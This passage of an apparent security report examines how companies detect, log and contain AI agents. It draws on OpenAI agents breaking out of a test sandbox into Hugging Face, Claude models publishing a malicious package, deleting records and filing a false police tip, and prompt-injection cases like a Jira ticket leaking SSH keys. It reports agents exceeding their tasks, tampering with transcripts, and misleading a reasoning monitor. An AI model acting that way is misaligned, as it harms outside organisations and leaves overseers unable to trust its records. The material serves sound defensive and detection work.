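OpenAI made the connection 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. None of its alerts concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the activity behind the 19 July alert targeted its own infrastructure and was not part of the Hugging Face compromise. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident only when they compared credentials.

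In the June alert, the most instructive failure, the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board. They then let the activity continue, apparently because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe machines. Analysts make a similar judgement when they close an alert about a coding agent because developers' agents often run odd commands. In both cases, people can correctly explain what the agent is doing and still miss that it has the wrong target.

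What the responders learned also didn't reach everyone who needed it. When OpenAI repaired Artifactory in July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered. The agents built a new board on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and used it to share the stolen credentials.

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Most of this history comes from OpenAI's own account, although it hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. The review by Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set those dates.

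### Instructions from other agents

The message board makes hijacking and overreach harder to tell apart. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some recruited agents that had little of their budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments.

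Many of these agents attacked Hugging Face after reading a message that proposed the attack. Prompt injection works the same way, but in this case no attacker wrote the message. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one cause of the incident.

Under the definitions above, these agents were still overreaching, because no intruder set the goal. But an analyst who searched their transcripts for planted instructions would have found thousands. An analyst who establishes that an agent changed course after reading something therefore also has to find out who wrote it. This will matter more as companies let agents assign work to one another.

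### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led other developers to review their own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A fourth incident became known in August.

All four occurred in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target,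 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching old transcripts. According to its September assessment, the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity.

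The incidents were hard to classify even with full transcripts. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that their targets were part of the simulation. By September it had withdrawn that interpretation. When researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding conversation, the copies were much more likely to identify the system as real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and reasoning biased towards continuing.

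Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is useful evidence, but investigators have to check it against what the agent could see.

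The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, were less serious. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not disclose how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works.

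On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one site, the model used a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders to submit a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

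A spam filter had handled the tip correctly without anyone learning that an AI company's agent had sent it. The website received a false message, as public forms often do, and only Anthropic had the record that explained it. Outsiders do sometimes notice, and according to Rijo, the operator of one of the link-shortening services contacted Anthropic.

The tip also shows how loosely some agents' authority is defined. The agent was told to perform tasks on web pages, which includes submitting forms. Most people would understand that this didn't cover a murder investigation, but neither a permission check nor an access log reflects that limit.

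### Whether an agent is an insider

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). These dangers closely match those of overreaching and hijacked agents. Attacker-run agents are outsiders, but one with stolen credentials can look like an employee whose account an intruder has taken over.

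Agents can end up with more access than their work requires, as employees do when they change roles and keep their old permissions. OpenAI gave its agents a shared Artifactory credential so that they could install packages. The credential allowed more than that, and the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. At Anthropic, the agents had an internet connection that nobody had meant to provide.

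Unlike a human insider, an agent often starts a session knowing little about the company, but it can learn quickly and leave what it learns for other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A company that follows Nadella's advice would give each agent fewer permissions and its own credentials, and would keep monitoring it after sign-in. OpenAI drew similar lessons from the incident.

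The comparison helps less in deciding what to look for. Insider-risk teams watch for signs of a motive, such as a grievance, debts or a planned move to a competitor. An agent has no such history. The nearest equivalent in the OpenAI case was a task the agent could not complete. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic likewise describes most of its October cases as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

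A blue team can look for repeated failures followed by a switch of tools, as in Codex's attempts to download Python on a Sophos customer's machine. This pattern may be an early sign of overreach. It is a weak sign by itself, since nearly all agents that show it are harmless, but it could help an analyst decide which sessions to read first.

Agents sometimes act for reasons other than the assigned task. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that work against a user's instructions to protect another model or influence an evaluation. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise in the four September incidents.

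Deterrence also works poorly on agents. An employee may leave a file alone for fear of dismissal or prosecution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. They expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. It is safer for defenders to keep logs where the agent cannot write to them.

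Clear limits seem to restrain agents better than the prospect of being caught. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial Codex product could cut the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. But Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that its target was real.

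Behavioural analytics assumes that past conduct predicts future conduct, which is less true of a model than of a person. Anthropic's internal research model ended its attack once it identified the systems as real, but it continued in most reruns from the same transcript. An upgrade can change conduct even more. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A company that upgraded its agent would keep the same account name and baseline even though the agent's behaviour had changed.

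An employee is also in only one place at a time, which makes impossible travel a useful check. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked at once from separate sandboxes, many with the same Artifactory credential. They also divided the work. One agent found and posted the Hugging Face credentials, and others used them. An analyst who reviewed one session at a time might see a search in one and a sign-in in another, and find neither especially alarming.

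### The argument that this was an ordinary failure

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that the intrusion does not call for new concepts, because OpenAI put software trained to attack systems into a sandbox that was not designed for hostile code. Every agent could reach Artifactory, which was connected to the internet to fetch packages. Many agents logged in to it with the same credential, so running them in separate containers did little to isolate them. In Horatau's view, OpenAI did not follow the long-standing practice of web browser designers, who assume that an attacker will eventually break out of a sandbox and add further barriers and monitoring for when that happens.

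Horatau is largely right about how the agents got out. OpenAI's remedies include stricter network limits, stronger isolation and more monitoring, all of which security engineers already recommended. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. Hugging Face's side of the intrusion was conventional too. Elastic says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour involved, but it matched them to the attack afterwards, which is easier than detecting it in progress.

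The agents' abilities still mattered. They found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and they replaced their message board a day after testing resumed on the repaired system. A skilled human team could have done the same, and Horatau would say that a good sandbox is built with such a team in mind. But few companies plan for a skilled intruder inside every automated job they run, and until recently they had little reason to.

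Isolation is also more practical for testing agents than for using them at work. A hacking test can run with no connection to other systems, but an agent that handles support tickets has to read text from strangers and act in the company's systems to do its job. A company should still limit that access, but some risk will remain that only detection can address.

Weak isolation also doesn't fully explain why OpenAI let the June run continue. Horatau rightly counts that decision as an operational mistake. The alert was easy to dismiss because the agents' assigned work resembled an attack, so responders couldn't tell from the port sweep alone whether anything was wrong. They would have had to compare the agents' actual targets with their assigned ones, which did not include Artifactory.

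## What records of prompts and tool calls add to detection

Endpoint products don't record what an employee asks an agent to do. The table shows what information analysts lack as a result in the Jira case from Li and colleagues, where an employee asks an agent for a summary and the agent reads the employee's SSH keys instead. The table is based on the assumption that an outsider planted an instruction in the ticket.

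| Step | EDR record | Agent-session record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | The employee asks for a summary of the ticket |
| Reading the ticket | The agent program connects to Jira | A call to the Jira tool, and the ticket's text, including the planted instruction |
| Reading the keys | The agent program opens a file in the SSH folder | A call to read the file, with the model's stated reason |
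| Sending them out | A connection to an unfamiliar address | A web request with a key in its contents |
| Reply | Nothing | A summary that doesn't mention the keys |

EDR would record much the same activity if the user had asked the agent why a code-hosting site was rejecting her SSH key. With the session record, an analyst can see that she asked only for a ticket summary, which doesn't require SSH keys, and can find the sentence that redirected the agent. The analyst can then remove that sentence and look for other agents that read it.

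### How Uber collects session records

Uber's system, ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response), collects such records from employees' laptops. For each session, a small program called the sensor gathers:

- the employee's prompts
- the agent's intermediate reasoning, as the model wrote it
- the calls to MCP tools, with their arguments and results
- the MCP servers set up on the laptop, and the Python and JavaScript packages installed there.

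Once an hour, the sensor reads the local history files that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code already keep, and joins the entries into sessions. It doesn't intercept anything, and each run takes about 0.2 seconds. Li and colleagues report that Uber had used ADR for more than ten months, on over 7,200 machines with more than 10,000 sessions a day.

This method requires no changes to the agents, but it is slow. Exposed credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared, so Uber later added hooks that block some prompts. The sensor must also support each tool's file format, and it would have nothing to read from a home-made agent that keeps no history.

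### Screening and investigation

At that volume, having a language model investigate every session closely would be expensive, so ADR's detector works in two tiers. In Tier 1, a model with a fixed prompt looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests involving credentials or permissions, and risky combinations of harmless-looking steps. It is supposed to close only clearly benign sessions and pass the rest to Tier 2.

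In Tier 2, an AI agent investigates. It can consult three sources of context:

- the source code of an MCP tool, which shows what the tool really does
- a library of known attack techniques, with guidance on detecting each one
- the company's security policies, with a check for violations.

The agent decides which sources to use. In the Jira case, it might check the policies on SSH keys. The source code would matter more if the theft had been built into the Jira tool itself.

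Uber adds to the attack library with an offline system called the Explorer, in which AI agents invent variations on known attacks and try them in a sandbox. The Explorer scores each variation as

F = ε × σ × τ^α,

where ε is how far the attack got, σ is how natural it looked and τ is how much damage it could do. Uber sets α to 1.2, which gives damage slightly more weight. Because the score is a product, an attack that fails at once or looks absurd scores close to zero however harmful it might have been. The highest-scoring attacks become the basis for the next round, and the most useful discoveries go into the library.

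### ADR-Bench

To test ADR, Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks that use 133 MCP servers. Forty-two of the tasks are malicious and cover 17 attack techniques, and the other 260 are ordinary work. They ran ADR with GPT-4o in Tier 1 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Tier 2, and compared it with three published detectors. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a prompt classifier with simple rules. GuardAgent checks an agent's behaviour against security policies. ALRPHFS matches behaviour to known attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model. They also ran all four detectors on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

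| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks found, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks found, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR-Bench probably favours ADR. Uber built both, ADR's attack library uses the same list of techniques as the benchmark, and the other detectors relied on their own rules and patterns instead of ADR's three sources. AgentDojo is a fairer comparison because people outside Uber made it. ADR still did best there, but ALRPHFS raised no more false alarms than ADR and missed only six attacks.

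On its own benchmark, ADR detected all five attacks that bypassed security controls and all four that disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. Permission abuse is the type closest to overreach, because the agent misuses access it already has. Five attacks are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests that a session record doesn't make overreach easy to recognise.

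Li and colleagues also tested the detector with parts removed. Without Tier 1, recall rose from 67% to about 80%, and two false alarms appeared. Tier 1 had apparently been closing some sessions that the Tier 2 agent would have recognised as attacks. Removing it also made each task take 52% longer and cost 3.1 cents instead of 2.4. If Uber's sessions cost the same as the benchmark tasks, the daily bill would rise from $240 to $310, which seems worth paying to find more attacks. False alarms are a better reason to keep Tier 1, since a rate of two in 260 would mean about 77 a day at Uber's volume.

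Of the sources of context, the source code helped most. Without it, recall fell to 57%, and the published scores imply about five false alarms. Without the attack library, recall fell to about 59%. Removing the policies made almost no difference, which Li and colleagues attribute to how obvious most of the benchmark's attacks were. Policies might matter more when an action is wrong only because the company forbids it.

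### From 260 harmless tasks to 10,000 sessions a day

A detector that raises no false alarms in 260 tasks could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.15%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)^260, which is 5% when p is about 0.0115. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 115 false alarms.

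Attacks are also much rarer in daily work than in the benchmark, where one task in seven is malicious. Suppose ten of the 10,000 sessions were attacks. At its benchmark recall, ADR would find about seven. If its false-alarm rate were at the upper bound, about one alert in 18 would be correct. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower, but 260 tasks are too few to establish that.

ADR's alerts were much less accurate at Uber than on the benchmark. Analysts labelled 34% of the alerts that reached them as true, 17% as true but harmless and 49% as false. The harmless ones came mainly from Uber's own security testers. Many of the false ones were long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. Li and colleagues say that ADR often escalated such sessions out of caution, so these false alerts are not directly comparable to errors on the benchmark, although analysts still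 had to read them.

Li and colleagues give these results as shares without saying how many alerts there were, so readers can't work out how often a harmless session raised one. There is also no way to know how many attacks ADR missed in daily use.

Most of the true alerts concerned exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds of credentials, of 26 kinds, that had inadvertently left the company's network. The multi-stage attacks that Li and colleagues describe were exercises. In one, they re-created a published attack in which an email automatically creates a Jira ticket containing hidden instructions, and ADR flagged the injection, the theft of credentials and the outgoing data. The field evidence therefore supports ADR mainly as a way to find leaked secrets, while the evidence that it can catch a real hijacking comes from tests.

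### What system activity reveals without the prompt

There would be less reason to collect prompts if a better detector could find the same attacks from system activity alone. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, using 4,047 agent sessions, some of which contained attacks. For each session they kept the agent's transcript, the list of tools it could use and a trace of its system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network.

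Ten detectors received the transcript and tool list, the system calls, or both. The scores below are averages across the detectors for four of the twelve kinds of attack. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
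| Copying secrets silently into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved references | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The silent theft hardly shows in the transcript because the malicious code is inside the tool. The agent calls the tool and gets a normal result, with no sign that the tool copied a secret. A sensor like Uber's would probably miss this unless the Tier 2 agent checked the tool's source code. Planted references have the opposite problem because their effect is almost entirely in the text.

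All ten detectors scored best on familiar kinds of attack when they used the combined records, and seven of the ten also did so on kinds missing from their training examples. But the highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.92, came from a small language model that King and colleagues trained on system calls alone. So detection doesn't always require the prompt, though an analyst may need it afterwards to explain what happened.

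The default rules of Falco, an open-source detection tool for Linux, were much less effective, scoring 0.57, even though Falco uses the same kind of system activity. King and colleagues attribute this to Falco's developers having calibrated the rules for servers.

These results may not carry over to employees' laptops. Each agent ran in its own container, so every system call in a trace belonged to one known session. King and colleagues exclude agents inside code editors and desktop applications, where many coding agents run. A laptop's EDR records mix the agent's activity with the employee's, and someone has to separate the two before a detector can classify the session.

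### Where to collect the records

Uber reads the history files that agents leave on the laptop. A company can also collect records through hooks, at a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, or from the operating system.

| Collection point | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's local history | Prompts, stated reasoning, tool calls and results | Unsupported agents, and anything the agent program leaves out |
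| Hooks | Prompts and tool calls as they happen | What a command does after it starts |
| Gateway | The full content of requests that pass through it | Local commands, and traffic that takes another route |
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections, including those of child programs | The purpose of an action, unless the tool also captures model traffic |

The open-source program numbat, from Perplexity, combines hooks, standard log feeds and saved session files. McRee (2026) tried it for a SANS Internet Storm Center post. He asked Claude Code to scan a network with nmap, and numbat recorded a finding labelled with the matching ATT&CK technique. One scan by one user is too little to judge accuracy by, but it shows that existing ATT&CK labels can apply to an agent's tool calls as well as to processes.

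Uber decided against a gateway. Li and colleagues say that gateways are easier to build but require changes to the agent programs, don't work with streamed replies and miss context such as the installed packages. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that a missing gateway record is meaningful only if the company forces all relevant traffic through the gateway.

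A collection point can miss many of the ways an agent acts. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 ways for an agent's decision to take effect, such as calling a remote tool, starting a command or scheduling a job for later. By its analysis, a basic gateway can check only one, calls to remote tools over the web. The agent program's own permission checks cover five, and monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13. Five of the 15, including scheduled jobs and processes that keep running after the tool call ends, are beyond the reach of any control outside the kernel.

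ActPlane, a kernel product, did worse in testing than the analysis suggests it could. Toyoda and colleagues ran it on 15 test actions, and it checked seven. The eight it missed included all seven tool calls, because its developers had not placed monitoring points on those routes. The tests used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the comparison is still theoretical.

Kernel monitoring produces detailed records that show little about what an agent was trying to do. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by also capturing the agent's conversation with the model. They use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to read messages just before encryption and just after decryption. Their software then matches each reply from the model with actions that the agent's child processes take within a tenth to half a second and that use file names or commands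 from the reply.

In one test of the monitoring tool AgentSight, a software project's instructions directed an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt caused the agent to send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second language model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. Monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

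This matching fails when the harmful action comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a malicious script to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, possibly after the agent has stopped, so nothing in the process tree connects the script to the agent. AgentLoupe instead labels each exchange with the model and attaches that label to every file the agent writes. Any other program that opens or runs one of those files inherits the label.

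Bao and colleagues traced the scheduled script back to the original request this way. In another test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into an AGENTS.md file and a later session obeyed it, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. Forever Security lacked that kind of evidence for the AGENTS.md file it found.

AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often its labels spread too far or get lost, and labels that spread to half the files on a laptop would be of little use. They ran their tests on Linux, as did Zheng and colleagues, whereas Uber's sensor runs on Macs.

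For a company that already has EDR, reading agents' local histories is probably the easiest first step. The histories add the prompts and tool calls to what EDR can record about each command. Matching the two sources by time and command takes extra work, and neither would reliably connect a scheduled job to the session that created it.

### Whether the records are true

In most of these arrangements, the agent program records its own actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the program. These records can be wrong even without malice. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool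 calls in 19 of 28 runs, with no sign that anything was missing.

A common safeguard for logs is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. It can't prevent a false entry from being written. Dai and colleagues modified an agent program to omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and to invent a sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

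Careful reading is also unreliable. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Three people read each altered copy, and a majority noticed the change in 37% of them.

A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the agent program and the model, and the processes and file changes that followed, in a place the agent program could not reach. Comparing this log with the agent's own record, using rules fixed in advance, revealed 64 of 66 alterations. The comparison also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all for real omissions by SWE-agent.

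The independent log has to cover both model traffic and system activity. In another experiment, the agent program reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, and wrote the same false result in its own record. The log of model traffic also contained the false result, but the log of processes showed that the test had failed.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) draws a related distinction between integrity and completeness. In an invented example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the entries the agent supplied. The fourth email may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and the log can't show which.

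Uber's sensor depends on files that the agent programs write, so ADR starts with the same weakness. A hijacked agent that can edit files on the laptop might also be able to change its history before the next hourly collection. This is a realistic concern for some agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that in four agents resembling OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, the part enforcing file restrictions had no more privilege than the part reading untrusted input. Collecting records through hooks as events happen and immediately sending them off the laptop would leave less time for tampering.

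The model's stated reasoning needs the most caution. It may explain an odd action, but it can also be wrong, as Mythos 5's was. An attacker could also plant text meant to influence the detector. Li and colleagues recognise this risk and rerun their benchmarks before changing a model or prompt, but the benchmarks test only attacks they already know. In the Jira case, the safer evidence is the request, the file the agent opened and the address it contacted, preferably with EDR confirming the last two.

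### Privacy and retention

A complete session record contains everything an employee typed to the agent, and often parts of the files the agent read. Employees may ask a work agent about a medical appointment, a dispute with a manager or a colleague's performance. An analyst might infer some of this from EDR records, but session records contain the exact words.

Uber automatically removes secrets from the records where it can, limits access to security staff, encrypts the records in transit and keeps them for 13 months. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. But automatic removal will miss some secrets, so the records are themselves valuable to an intruder.

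Keeping records for longer lets a company find older intrusions. Anthropic found one seven months after it happened, which a company that deleted its records after 90 days could not have done.

Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed to check a particular claim, with limits on access and retention. This works well for questions that can be defined in advance, such as whether a person approved each outgoing email. Checking whether an agent did what the employee wanted is harder, because the answer depends on the exact wording of the request. A company could keep the full text of requests for less time than the list of tool calls, but it would then be unable to explain some older incidents.

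### Logging standards

No common standard yet requires the records an analyst would need for the Jira case. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, the protocol has no built-in audit trail. As a result, each product logs tool calls in its own way or not at all.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Coverage depends on how an agent is used, so many ordinary coding agents may not be covered. Zhao notes that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September.

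The draft on agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues requires audit records that reveal tampering. However, Zhao points out that the minimum fields include the action but not details such as an email's recipient. A record that met the minimum could show that the agent in the Jira case sent a web request, but not where the request went.

Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a fuller format in *Agentic process evidence*. They work for JFrog, which makes the Artifactory package store that OpenAI's agents misused. Their session log records prompts, tool calls, replies and other events in order. When an agent's work leads to a change in a company's code, a signed statement links that change to the sessions behind it and to the employee responsible. An analyst who found a malicious package in the code could then look up the request that led to it.

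Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove that a record is complete or true. They describe the system but report no results from using it. Their format also makes the model's name optional in a session log. Without that name, an analyst couldn't tell whether an agent's behaviour had changed because of an attack or because the company had upgraded the model.

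## How to stop an agent and undo what it did

Once a session record shows that an agent sent an employee's SSH keys to an outsider, as in the Jira case, the SOC has to stop the agent. EDR and identity products can quickly kill the process, isolate the machine from the network, or reset the password. These responses work well against malware on one laptop or an intruder using one account. But an agent can spread its work over several machines and accounts, in which case each response stops only part of it.

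| Response | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the agent's process | The agent's loop on that machine | Programs it left running, scheduled scripts, cloud sessions, other agents it started |
| Isolate the laptop | Traffic between the laptop and other systems | Cloud sessions, anyone using a copied key, scripts that need no network |
| Reset the password | New sign-ins with the old password | Live tokens, SSH and API keys, access granted to outside services |

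Killing Claude Code on the Mac that Elastic investigated would have left the tunnels open, because macOS was keeping them running. Isolating a laptop doesn't end a Claude Cowork session on Anthropic's servers. After a password reset, a token may keep working until it expires, which takes eight hours in Microsoft's example, unless the service checks whether it has been revoked.

Agents can also leave instructions for later sessions. Many keep notes in a memory file or read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md, and none of the three responses changes those files. In Bao and colleagues' test, a later session followed a malicious instruction that an earlier one had written, so a hijacked agent may resume the attack after a restart.

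The agents that broke into Hugging Face used several of these footholds at once. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they took full control of one server and installed self-restarting programs on eleven machines. They also copied a signing key that let them create valid tokens, so revoking every stolen token would not have locked them out.

### What a responder has to be able to stop

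A SOC needs a separate way to stop each part of an agent's activity, and a record of which parts belong together:

- The session is one run of the agent, on a laptop or in the cloud. Pausing it keeps the conversation available as evidence.
- Its descendants are the background programs and other agents that the session started.
- Its access includes every token and key that the agent held or could have read, and the agent's own identity if it has one.
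- Its stored state includes memory, instruction files, settings, MCP servers and scheduled jobs.
- The machine or cloud environment is the bluntest unit, because stopping it also stops everyone else's work there.

An agent is easiest to cut off when it has its own identity. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced controls that restrict a risky agent without restricting the employee's own access. Microsoft is also giving Entra identities to agents on other companies' platforms, including Salesforce, Google and Amazon, and expects to finish in December. A home-made script that uses an employee's token has no identity of its own to disable, so the SOC has to revoke the token, which also interrupts the employee.

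### Containing one compromised coding agent

Suppose Forever Security had arrived too late, and the developer's agent had installed the malicious package named in AGENTS.md. The package copied the developer's SSH keys. The agent went on to schedule a script to run every hour, add a line to its memory file and start a second session in the cloud. A SOC could contain it in this order, with the steps that prevent further damage first:

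1. Isolate the laptop with the EDR product, which cuts its connections except the one to the EDR vendor. The hourly script may still run, but it can't send anything out. The laptop should stay switched on, because a restart can destroy evidence.
2. Stop the cloud session from the provider's administration page, within the same few minutes if possible. That session doesn't depend on the laptop and may hold copies of the keys.
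3. Revoke the developer's live sessions and tokens, then replace the keys and passwords from a different computer, because the malicious package could capture a new password typed on the laptop. Replace every secret the agent could have read, including those that don't appear in the logs. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, because the agents had split, scrambled and compressed their traffic.
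4. Copy the session history, memory file, settings and process records to a place the agent can't write to. They may contain the planted instruction and the only explanation of what the agent did.
5. Remove the package, the hourly script, the new line in the memory file, any added MCP servers and AGENTS.md itself. Wiping the laptop is more thorough, but a planted file in a shared code repository will come back with the next download.
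6. Check what the stolen keys could have changed elsewhere. The agents at Hugging Face gained permission to change its source code. The company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages still matched their expected digests, which are fingerprints of a file's contents.
7. Search other employees' session records for the planted instruction, and contain any agent that read it.
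8. Start a new session with an empty memory and fewer permissions.

If an agent has overreached without an attacker's involvement, pausing its session may be enough as a first step, and the developer can keep using the laptop. If an attacker is running the agent, the victim usually has no session to pause and has to rely on cutting off network access and credentials.

Some damage is permanent. A company can restore deleted files from a backup and reverse a change to its code, but it can't recall a customer list that someone has copied. Deleting a malicious package from a public repository doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it, such as the fifteen systems that installed the package Claude Mythos 5 published.

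### How much time there is

The faster an agent acts, the sooner the SOC has to take the first three steps. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay of the July attack, counts 17,613 logged actions. The daily counts noze reports from Hugging Face's technical timeline add up to the same number.

| Date in July 2026 | Main activity | Actions | Average per hour |
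|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up communications | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 | Spreading through servers and networks | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 | Copying data out, securing access and cleaning up | 1,130 | 79 |

The activity ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, so the first and last rates cover only part of a day. Over those 107.8 hours, there were about 163 actions an hour on average (17,613 / 107.8), or one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, there was one every 11 seconds.

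At the rate of 11 July, the agents would take an average of 160 more actions, and at most 320, before Uber's hourly sensor passed the record of any given action to the detector. Li and colleagues report that the detector takes an average of 18.5 seconds per benchmark task, enough time for one or two more actions. If an analyst opened the alert at once and spent ten minutes on it, the time SANS Institute used in its staffing estimate, the agents could take another 53. If six such alerts were ahead of it in one analyst's queue, the wait would be an hour longer and the agents could take 320 more actions.

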